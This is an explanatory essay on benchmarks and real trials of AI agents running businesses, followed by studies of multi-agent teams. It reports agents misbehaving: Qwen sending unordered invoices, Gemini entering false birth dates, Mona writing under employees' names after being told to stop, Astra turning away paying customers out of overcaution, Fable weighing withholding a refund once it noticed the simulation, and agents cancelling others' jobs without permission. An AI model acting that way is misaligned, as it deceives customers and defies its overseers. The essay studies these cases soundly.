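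The agent has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertising, developing the product, adding computing capacity, supporting customers and negotiating with large clients. It also has a database of 19 tables, which it can search by writing code. (Another benchmark from June 2026 has the same name: Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, tested five models on 13 scenarios about moving capital between business units when a chief executive's advisers disagree.)

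NovaMind's potential customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and expects higher quality at a higher price, but the agent can't see the budget or the expectations. Suppose a customer is satisfied with the product at $12 a month but would expect a better one at $25. If NovaMind raises the price to $25 without improving the product, the customer stays until the next monthly bill and then cancels. The agent sees the cancellation, but an outage, too many ads in the product or a competitor's new release could also have caused it. The agent has to work out the cause from complaints, support requests and other customers' records.

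The company pays for development and advertising immediately, but subscribers pay on their billing dates and research projects take weeks to finish. Customers remember bad service, so the effects of an outage last after the company has fixed it. A competitor regularly raises the quality that customers expect, and it copies NovaMind's general improvements more easily than those designed for one group of customers. The task became much easier when the researchers weakened or removed this competitor.

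At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold clears the agent's record of its past actions and keeps only the agent's instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. An agent that doesn't note why it cut a price therefore has to work out the reason later from the database.

### Large profits and frequent bankruptcies

The Decoder reported that in CEO-Bench's first results, only three of 14 models finished their best run with more than $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $47.15 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million. The older Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests in Fable's best run, so that result was not entirely Fable's. In another of its three runs, Fable refused to continue.

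The researchers have since published new results for 16 models, with three runs each. Again only three models kept their starting capital in their best run, but they made much less:

| Manager | Final cash, best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
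| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 |

The program's result is the same in both sets, but three models beat it in the first set and none did in the second. GPT-5.5's best result fell from $21.3 million to $33,000. A dollar figure from CEO-Bench is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which set it comes from. The newer set also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

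Results varied almost as much between runs of the same model as between models. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $10 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Across all 16 models, 25 of 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Ranking models by their best run favors erratic ones. An agent with a one-in-three chance of a good run has a 70% chance of getting at least one in three attempts, but the owner of a real firm gets only one attempt. If bankruptcy counts as zero, Sol's average over its three runs is about $3.8 million, still almost four times the starting capital. An investor with money in many such firms might accept the risk, but an owner with everything in one firm probably would not.

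Survival is an even worse measure of success. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, yet each ended with less than 40% of its starting money. Ranked by survival, Kimi would still place above Fable. EnterpriseArena, an early 2026 benchmark of corporate finance, is often summarized by its survival rate, with the company lasting to the end in 16% of runs.

### How the companies failed

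Excessive caution was one common failure. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs and protecting its cash, which kept the company in business until day 500 but never made it profitable. Fable's best run had lost almost $375,000 by day 30, because it was paying for advertising, development and capacity before it had many subscribers. A manager who judged that plan by the company's bank balance would have abandoned it.

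Other companies grew and then lost their money or their customers. In the newer results, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through one run but finished it with $33,000. In its best run, Sol gained customers faster than Fable or Opus 4.8, but it let the number fall to zero by day 420 and kept the cash. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. Fable kept a smaller group of subscribers into the final week and was still revising its plan late in the run.

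Letting customers leave could be sensible in CEO-Bench, because the simulation ends on a known day and only cash counts. A company with $11 million and no customers scores higher than one with $10 million and a thriving business, though a real owner would usually prefer the second. Results like Sol's may therefore show that a model can exploit a fixed deadline, which is a strategic skill but a different one from building a firm that lasts.

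The researchers found that better models spent more of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group, forecast their cash four weeks ahead with less error, reacted faster to competitors and wrote more plans of the form "if this happens, do that". Fable also put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular groups, which are harder for the competitor to copy. These findings are suggestive at best, because the researchers compared a few strong models with a few weak ones that differ in many other ways, and measured planning by how often a model wrote the word "if".

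Scaffolds caused some of the failures. In the first results, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 acted less often and made less money in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex than in the researchers' simpler scaffold. Fable and Sol later showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect the cause is the coding tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software development. A company that put its coding assistant in charge of pricing could have the same problem.

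Even when the simulation was shortened to 50 days, only GPT-5.5 made a profit in the first results. The researchers conclude that most models have trouble coordinating decisions even toward a near goal. But 50 days leaves little time for investments to pay off. Fable was losing money at day 30 of its best run in the longer simulation, so a loss in the short version is weak evidence of bad management.

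### The program that beat the models

The program at the top of the table uses no AI. It sets its prices once and sells to one customer group, spending $6,000 a day on development and $750 a day on advertising for that group. It adds or removes computing capacity based on recent use and increases its operations budget as it gains subscribers. It does no market research and never negotiates with large clients.

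The program had two advantages over the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of it and reported the best. They tested all 24 with the same random seed as the models' runs, which fixes the simulation's chance events. They also gave the program the best advertising channel for its customer group, which an agent has to discover by spending money. The $15.76 million therefore came from a simple plan chosen with hindsight, which might do badly in a market with different customers.

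It does show that a simple plan could have earned more than $15 million in this market, and every model had the tools to carry one out. Serving one group well and changing little would have beaten all the models' elaborate analysis, such as Fable's detailed forecast of when each set of customers would pay. A fair contest would involve choosing the program's settings in some simulated markets and then comparing the program with models in others.

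### Swapping one manager

NovaMind's competitor is a set of formulas, so CEO-Bench can't test whether a model can outmanage other decision-makers. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in the same market for 500 days, each run by a different language model. Every company starts with $500,000 and the same resources. Once a week, each model sets its prices, stock orders, marketing, development and capacity without seeing its rivals' private records. The market has room for about 690 purchases on a normal day, so a sale for one company often means one fewer for another.

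A company's score is

final cash + resale value of its stock − its value at the start.

A high score in a shared market can have several causes. The manager may be good, the rivals may be poor, or the company may have gained only what its rivals lost. To separate these, Yan and colleagues use a method called matched replacement. They run the market with all eight models, then run it again with one manager replaced by a fixed-rule program. The program takes over the same company, in a market with the same random seed and the same seven rival models. The rivals can still change their decisions in response to the new manager. Comparing the two runs gives

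change in the whole market = change for the company + total change for its rivals.

For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the program in running a company, that company ended up $131,550 better off on average. Its seven rivals ended up $221,220 worse off in total, so the eight companies together were about $89,700 worse off. GPT-6 Astra made its own company $116,360 better off, slightly less than Sol did, but its rivals also ended up $350,330 better off in total.

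The full results, in thousands of dollars, were as follows. The first column averages each manager's score over 24 runs, and the others compare a model with the program that replaced it:

| Manager | Average score | Change for own company | Change for rivals | Change in market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | +116 | +350 | +467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | +132 | −221 | −90 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | +23 | +134 | +157 |
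| Program with fixed rules | −47 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | +14 | −98 | −84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | −53 | +109 | +56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 |

Only three models had a positive average score, and the program did better than the other five. Of the 216 companies, 16 went bankrupt, a much lower rate than in CEO-Bench, but 145 ended with a negative score. The markets as a whole also lost money, though Astra made the total loss smaller.

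Yan and colleagues use the models' records to suggest why Astra and Sol affected their rivals so differently. Astra repeatedly reduced its stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and cut back when demand weakened. Sol's rivals lost more in sales than they saved in spending, while Astra's rivals saved more than they lost. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the researchers did not test it by changing either model's strategy.

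Claude Sonnet 5 lost $195,660 when Sol was in the market, which was 88% of the total loss among Sol's rivals. Without that loss, Sol's effect on the market would have been a gain of about $106,000. Sonnet spent more on development and innovation when it faced Sol, so the loss may have been partly its own mistake. A human rival or a stronger model might have responded to Sol differently.

The scores also leave out customers, so a loss for the eight companies may not be a loss for society. If a manager starts a price war that costs the companies $90,000 and saves their customers $150,000, the market column shows only the $90,000 loss. It would be more worrying if managers learned to keep prices high together, because every company's score would rise at the customers' expense and the market column would show an improvement.

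The overall ranking is more reliable than any single effect. It stayed the same when Yan and colleagues averaged three runs of every market under one random seed, although Qwen's small profit became a loss in some of those runs. Sol's effect on the market was negative under two of the three seeds and positive under the third. Only four of the 56 possible effects of one model on another were fairly stable, including Sol's effect on Sonnet.

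The choice of program could also have distorted the comparison. Yan and colleagues chose its rules in separate simulations with nine companies, then used it in markets with eight companies and the same number of customers, which may have made it easier for the program to do well. As a check, they replaced each model with a manager that never changes its company's initial policies. For seven of the eight models, this did not change whether the effect on the market was positive or negative.

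### A vending machine for a year

Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, tests a narrower ability called coherence, which means continuing to act sensibly toward the same goal over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for 365 days. It finds suppliers, orders products, sets prices and restocks. Each task is easy, but the agent has to remember for months what it has ordered and which suppliers overcharge.

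Claude Fable 5 ended a year of running a simulated vending machine with about $5,700 on average over five runs, more than eleven times its starting money. Its balance fluctuated at first and then grew steadily, because an agent that has found good suppliers and popular products can keep relying on them. In CEO-Bench, by contrast, its balance fell for weeks and then swung up and down. Success with the vending machine is therefore evidence that a model can stick to a routine, but only weak evidence that it will change course when it should.

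The suppliers in Vending-Bench are also language models, which may be easier to persuade than a real wholesaler. According to The Decoder, CEO-Bench uses fixed rules instead because its researchers worry that a language-model supplier could reward an agent for promises that no real business would accept. Trials with real money and customers avoid this problem but are much smaller.

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year on Vending-Bench 2. Some accounts call this figure a "human baseline", but no person earned it by playing. Fable's $5,700 is about a tenth of the estimate, so there is a lot of room for improvement, but the gap is not a measured difference between Fable and people.

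### The missing managers

Few business simulations have a human baseline, and CEO-Bench and CEO Arena don't either. One exception is a 2024 experiment in which University of Cambridge researchers compared how well GPT-4o, students and bank executives ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, including profit. But the simulated board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best human players, because the model coped badly with sudden shocks such as a collapse in demand.

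That result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o is long out of date and none of the executives ran a car company. Still, GPT-4o's combination of fast growth and poor resilience resembles Sol's record in CEO-Bench. The newer tests included no people, so nobody knows whether human managers would have avoided those bankruptcies.

A fixed-rule program can serve some of the purposes of a human baseline. It costs almost nothing to run and always follows the same policy, so researchers can use it to check whether a model's analysis earns more than a simple plan would. In CEO Arena it also gives every model the same replacement, which would be hard to arrange with people. But the comparison depends on how well the researchers chose the rules, because bad settings make every model look competent and settings chosen with hindsight can make a good model look incompetent. The program also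 can't show how a manager would react to an event that its rules don't cover.

An oracle baseline estimates how well a player could do with information that real players don't have. CEO-Bench calculates one by adding up what all 26 customer groups would pay at the highest prices they would accept, about $6.69 billion, and subtracting about $2.16 billion in costs. It then multiplies the result by 0.49 to allow for slow sales, failed negotiations and customer complaints, which leaves about $2.2 billion. The factor of 0.49 is a judgment, and the paper doesn't claim that any strategy could reach this sum.

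Fable's $12.63 million is about 0.6% of that estimate. The benchmark is far from solved, but the gap reflects both bad decisions and ignorance that no manager could have avoided. Fable is close to human performance if an experienced software executive would finish with $15 million, but far below it if the executive would finish with $500 million. Neither an oracle's result nor the best of the 540 plans that RehearsalBench's computer search tried at each bank shows how well a human would do.

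A human comparison would be expensive but possible. If a manager spent one hour on each of NovaMind's 71 weeks, a full run would take about two weeks of ordinary work. Fable's best run cost $265 in computing. Choosing the people would be harder. A single executive would have to query a database and write code, which most executives leave to their staff. A small team with an analyst, a marketer and someone who had run a subscription business would probably do better. The team would be the better baseline for a test of institution-scale work, even though it would cost several times as much.

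## Running a real business

Every simulated market has customers because a designer put them there, but a real market may have none for a particular product. If couriers are happy with their vans, the bicycle maker could set a sensible price, build repair depots in every city and still lose money on cargo bikes. Even a simple plan could make money in CEO-Bench, so a manager who lost money there had missed something, whereas a real founder may lose money simply because the idea was hopeless.

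Real businesses also face obstacles that most simulations leave out. Banks and websites check identities and restrict automated accounts, customers invent reasons for a discount, and some profitable contracts are illegal. Fraud can also be profitable, at least for a while, so profit alone is a poor measure of how well an agent runs a firm.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three leading models thought of their own businesses and tried to make a profit from them. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses launched on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email.

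The rules allowed no human help and no "cold outreach", meaning unsolicited messages to possible customers. Each business had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something that people could not get just by asking a chatbot. All fifteen lost money:

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
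| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

The real losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

Astra ranked first without selling anything because the ranking used average profit and Astra spent the least. Andon Labs wrote that it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". All fifteen entrants lost money on average, so a business that did nothing at all would have ranked above them. All 12 sales in the benchmark came through Google's advertising service, and Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, filed 21 requests for human help, and read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers.

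Astra's calculation had some basis. Fable spent about $156 and took in about $63 per sale, so its advertising was a bad investment over these three days. But Astra had hardly any data when it gave up on selling, and a founder can't learn whether anyone wants an idea without paying to test it. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, attributes Astra's conclusion more to pessimism than to evidence.

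Fable did find some demand. It sold four energy-code reports to builders applying for permits, for $316, and two orders of same-day funeral programs, for $338. The funeral business had the largest loss of all fifteen, because it spent more than $800 to get those two orders. Neon needed the least help, partly because it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and promised customers things it did not yet have.

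### How much the losses show

Hardly any human founders make a profit in the first three days. New shops and cafés often lose money for months while paying for equipment and waiting for regular customers, and many never make a profit. An online service costs less to set up, but its founder still has to pay for advertisements that don't work before finding one that does. A loss after 77 hours is therefore no evidence that a model is a worse founder than a person.

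The share of visitors who became customers is more informative. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. With 11 sales, luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though a three-day-old business has no reviews or returning customers. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, still slightly less than the $1,711 Fable spent, because its prices were too low for what it paid to attract each customer.

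Five businesses per model is also too few to rank the models reliably. The funeral business accounts for half of Fable's total loss, and the gap between Astra and Fable could easily be due to chance. The gap between Astra and Neon is harder to attribute to chance, but it mostly reflects which model spent less.

The ban on cold outreach closed off a common way for a new business to find its first customers. A trial without that rule, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), went no better. Each of seven models had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Grok 4.5 emailed job seekers so often that one started a public discussion about the spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350 in total, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs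 stopped the run and voided the invoices.

If a few recipients had paid, Qwen would easily have ranked first by profit. This is a good reason for Andon Labs' outreach rule, even though it makes selling harder. The trial doesn't show that the rule made no difference in MMM-Bench, because the models were different, had less money, and chose to spend most of their time asleep.

A comparison with human founders given the same $1,000, 77 hours and rules would help most. Most people might also lose money, and some would sensibly spend nothing. Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results support the first claim for very short trials, but they provide little evidence about whether models are getting close.

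### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs have followed one business for much longer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The trial was partly a simulation, since Andon Labs also secretly played the wholesaler and the agent's email tool could not reach anyone outside.

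The agent found suppliers quickly but lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. An employee questioned its 25% staff discount, since nearly all its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

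Anthropic blamed many of these mistakes on the scaffold, and on training that had made the model too willing to please. For the second phase (*Project Vend*, 2025), the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and improved the tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before it bought anything. Anthropic also instructed it to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

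Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. They helped because a model that forgets last week's mistake can still follow a procedure that prevents a repeat. Adding a second agent as chief executive was less useful. That agent cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

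The improvement does not show how much a scaffold can achieve by itself, because the model changed too. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for deals. To separate the effects of the scaffold and the model, Anthropic could run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, in shops with similar customers.

In the second phase, the agents were still far from working alone. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. People had to approve purchases throughout.

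### A café, a shop and four radio stations

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported the following month that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of about $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so the café was trading better than the remaining balance suggested. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona bought 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name because it expected a faster reply, and did so again under a colleague's name after being told to stop.

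Andon Labs later replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) said that GPT seemed to be doing better. Gemini had once agreed to a 99% discount, while GPT refused to give an influencer even a free item in exchange for publicity. But Gemini had managed the unusual demand that followed the café's launch, so the two periods are not comparable.

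When Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the café's opening hours, it replied that they were the best possible because there were no sales outside them. But the café had never been open outside those hours, and it would have had to open at 7 a.m. for a while to find out whether people would buy coffee then. By November, the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that Mona's computing costs equaled or exceeded the café's revenue on many days.

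The company's San Francisco shop began with $100,000, a three-year lease and an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop was still losing money in September, after that deadline had passed. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna therefore did not have to meet all of an employer's obligations.

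Four models also ran radio stations with $20 each and had to find their own sponsors. According to Barrett Media (2026), they earned a few hundred dollars between them in about six months. Petersson says the stations spent money almost as soon as it arrived, often on new songs, and he saw little sign of long-term investment.

### Simulated profits and real losses

GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing in MMM-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than $11 million in its best CEO-Bench run, but when it took over a live phone app for 24 hours in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it earned no new revenue and lost $447.

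Time explains part of this contrast, because an agent in a simulated year has hundreds of days to recover from a bad start. But the café and the shop had months and still lost money.

A more likely explanation for those two is a lack of demand. Project Vend's office shop had customers who told the agent what they wanted, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. The café had to attract strangers who could buy coffee elsewhere. Agents may be able to serve existing customers but be poor at attracting new ones. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the office shop also had a lot of human support.

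Agents may also behave differently when they notice they are in a simulation. Petersson describes a run in which Fable considered withholding a refund for a defective product because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. Withholding refunds raises simulated profits, and an agent that treats real customers better would earn less. Petersson also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench, and he links the drop to Anthropic removing training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, simulated profits partly reflect how closely a model's training resembles the test.

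Ordinary weaknesses at practical work probably matter too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. None met its standard for an employee, and a lack of customers can't explain that result.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would take small online shops that already make a profit, randomly assign some to agents, and leave the rest with their owners. They would also give agents and human founders the same amount of money to start new shops, and run all four groups for at least six months. If agents matched the owners but did worse than the founders, their weakness would be in finding demand. If they did worse in both comparisons, the problem would be daily management or signing up with banks and websites. Having a person handle sign-ups for some agents could show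 which.

The same agents would also run simulated copies of the existing shops. If they made high profits in the copies but lost money in the real shops, either the simulation would have left something out or the agents would have recognized that it was a simulation. Andon Labs has a method that could help distinguish between these explanations. It copies a real business together with the agent's history and simulates only what happens next. Petersson says that agents are then much less likely to notice the simulation, at least at first.

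Such an experiment would need many more businesses than MMM-Bench had. If results varied as much as they did there, each group would need about 25 businesses for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $100. Results would probably vary more over six months, so the groups would have to be larger.

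## Groups of AI agents working as an organization

In most of the tests above, one agent made all the decisions for a business, whereas a real firm divides them among many people. AI developers can also divide decisions among many copies of a model, and Forethought's coup scenario assumes that a few plotters could use millions of copies. In experiments so far, teams of agents have done much better than single agents on some work that splits into separate parts, and much worse on work where each step depends on the last.

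### What extra copies add and cost

Suppose the bicycle maker wants to know which of 40 cities to enter first. Studying one city takes an agent two hours. Comparing the cities afterwards takes 20 hours, and only one agent can do it. A single agent needs 100 hours for the whole job, ten agents need 28 and forty need 22. A thousand agents would be no faster than forty, because the comparison would still take 20 hours.

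Agents can also specialize, each with its own instructions and tools. One can keep the accounts while another replies to couriers. They can share memory more easily than people can, because a new copy can start with all the notes earlier copies wrote, while a new employee may take months to learn the business.

Coordination uses up some of these gains. Forty agents form 780 pairs, so they can't all discuss everything with each other. If they report to a leader instead, each report leaves something out, and the leader's mistakes affect everyone. Errors also pass from one agent to the next. If one agent misreads the date of a diesel ban, another may plan the city's repair depots around the wrong year.

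Copies of the same model are poor at catching such errors because, like the pooled forecasting bots, they tend to make the same ones. Suppose five agents vote on whether to enter a city, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong 16% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they always make the same mistake.

### Google's comparison of single agents and teams

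*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by Google researchers, is the broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. It tested up to nine models on six benchmarks, each working alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, a lead agent divided the work, checked the results and combined them. Decentralized teams debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a leader, but workers could also talk to each other. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget.

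The table shows average success rates for three of these arrangements, some of them calculated from published percentage changes:

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
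| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Only financial analysis gained much from teams. One agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. The leader then combined their findings. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on office tasks (66%) and web research (35%).

The Minecraft tasks involve crafting objects in a fixed order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, although neither job needed an agent of its own. The team then had to use part of its budget on messages.

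In five of the six kinds of task, teams with a leader did better than teams whose members never communicated. In web research, these centralized teams did better with a weak leader and strong workers than with a strong leader and weak workers.

Kim and colleagues also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, not multiples of the error rate. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

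Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This is partly because a high score leaves less room for improvement. Teams could still be useful as models improve, since institutions can give teams harder problems, on which a single agent still mostly fails.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of team structure, but they remove a major reason for using many copies, which is to put more thought into a problem than one agent can. Attempts averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), so team members had few left for reasoning after exchanging messages. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now out of date.

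### Larger groups

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. From results with smaller teams, they estimated that ten agents would need about 22 times as many turns as one agent, because the number of messages grows faster than the number of agents. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different roles in an online game world, on tasks that took more than 50 rounds. It used four fairly small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, and the best completed 52% of the tasks. Teams failed because communication broke down, agents confused their roles or the group lost track of its plan.

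Much larger groups can still do useful work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a result that many OpenAI agents produced together in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits large groups because one agent can check another's step before building on it. Large groups can also coordinate without being prompted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents did so during a July 2026 security incident. Estimates from teams of fewer than ten agents are therefore a poor guide to what a thousand can do.

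### Why teams can be less safe than their members

A team of agents can behave worse than the same model working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one Claude agent or a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

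The agents had to choose between missing sepsis cases and spending too much. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated only 27 of those 28 and discharged the rest of the test patients would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A safety test of a single agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

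Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. The manager had split the program into eight parts, and each programmer could finish its part without running the whole program on patient data. Mythos Preview teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did and discovered harm less often. When they discovered it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents explained the harm away or left it to somebody else.

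A statistical comparison supports this explanation. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. However, runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified these behaviors from the agents' records. It had to quote evidence, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased it. The explanation was also weaker for the news job, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

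### Why a safety lead helped more than a group chat

In one version of the experiment, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change anyone's files. On average, this raised the share of caught sepsis cases by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A group chat raised it by about 13 points, which was not statistically significant, though it partly closed the gap for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

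An agent can report a problem in a chat, but fixing it may still be nobody's job. A safety lead has to look for problems and has the authority to fix them. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, probably because each could still leave the problem to the others. Peer review did not close it either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program.

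Srinivasan and colleagues also had the manager write a safety document before dividing the work. The document made the programmers' choices more cautious but did not lead them to test the whole program more often. Using both the document and the safety lead worked best, with a gain of 32 points on the sepsis job. On the news job, Opus 4.6 teams with both were still 8 points below the single agent. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may respond differently.

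Diffusion of responsibility would also hamper strategic work. At the bicycle firm, the agents in charge of prices, depots and purchasing could each do their job well without any of them noticing that the firm would run out of cash in June. The same problem could hinder many agents attempting a takeover, but a group that appointed a capable leader might avoid it.

### Agents that share a budget

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams all worked for the same client, but in many organizations people with different priorities compete for the same money or equipment. Paliskara and colleagues tested teams in which each person had their own agent against a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one experiment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value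 and the team achieved 30%. Teams whose agents could not exchange messages achieved only 7%.

The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often canceled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, probably because canceling a minor job left more of the budget for important ones. A group can therefore score well even when its agents behave in ways an employer would not tolerate.

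Adding a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value solved much of the problem, and teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator. But a lead hardly helped when personal assistants ordered a meal or booked a trip for a group. One person in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with a lead in charge of payment, 47% of the new orders met the request, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%.

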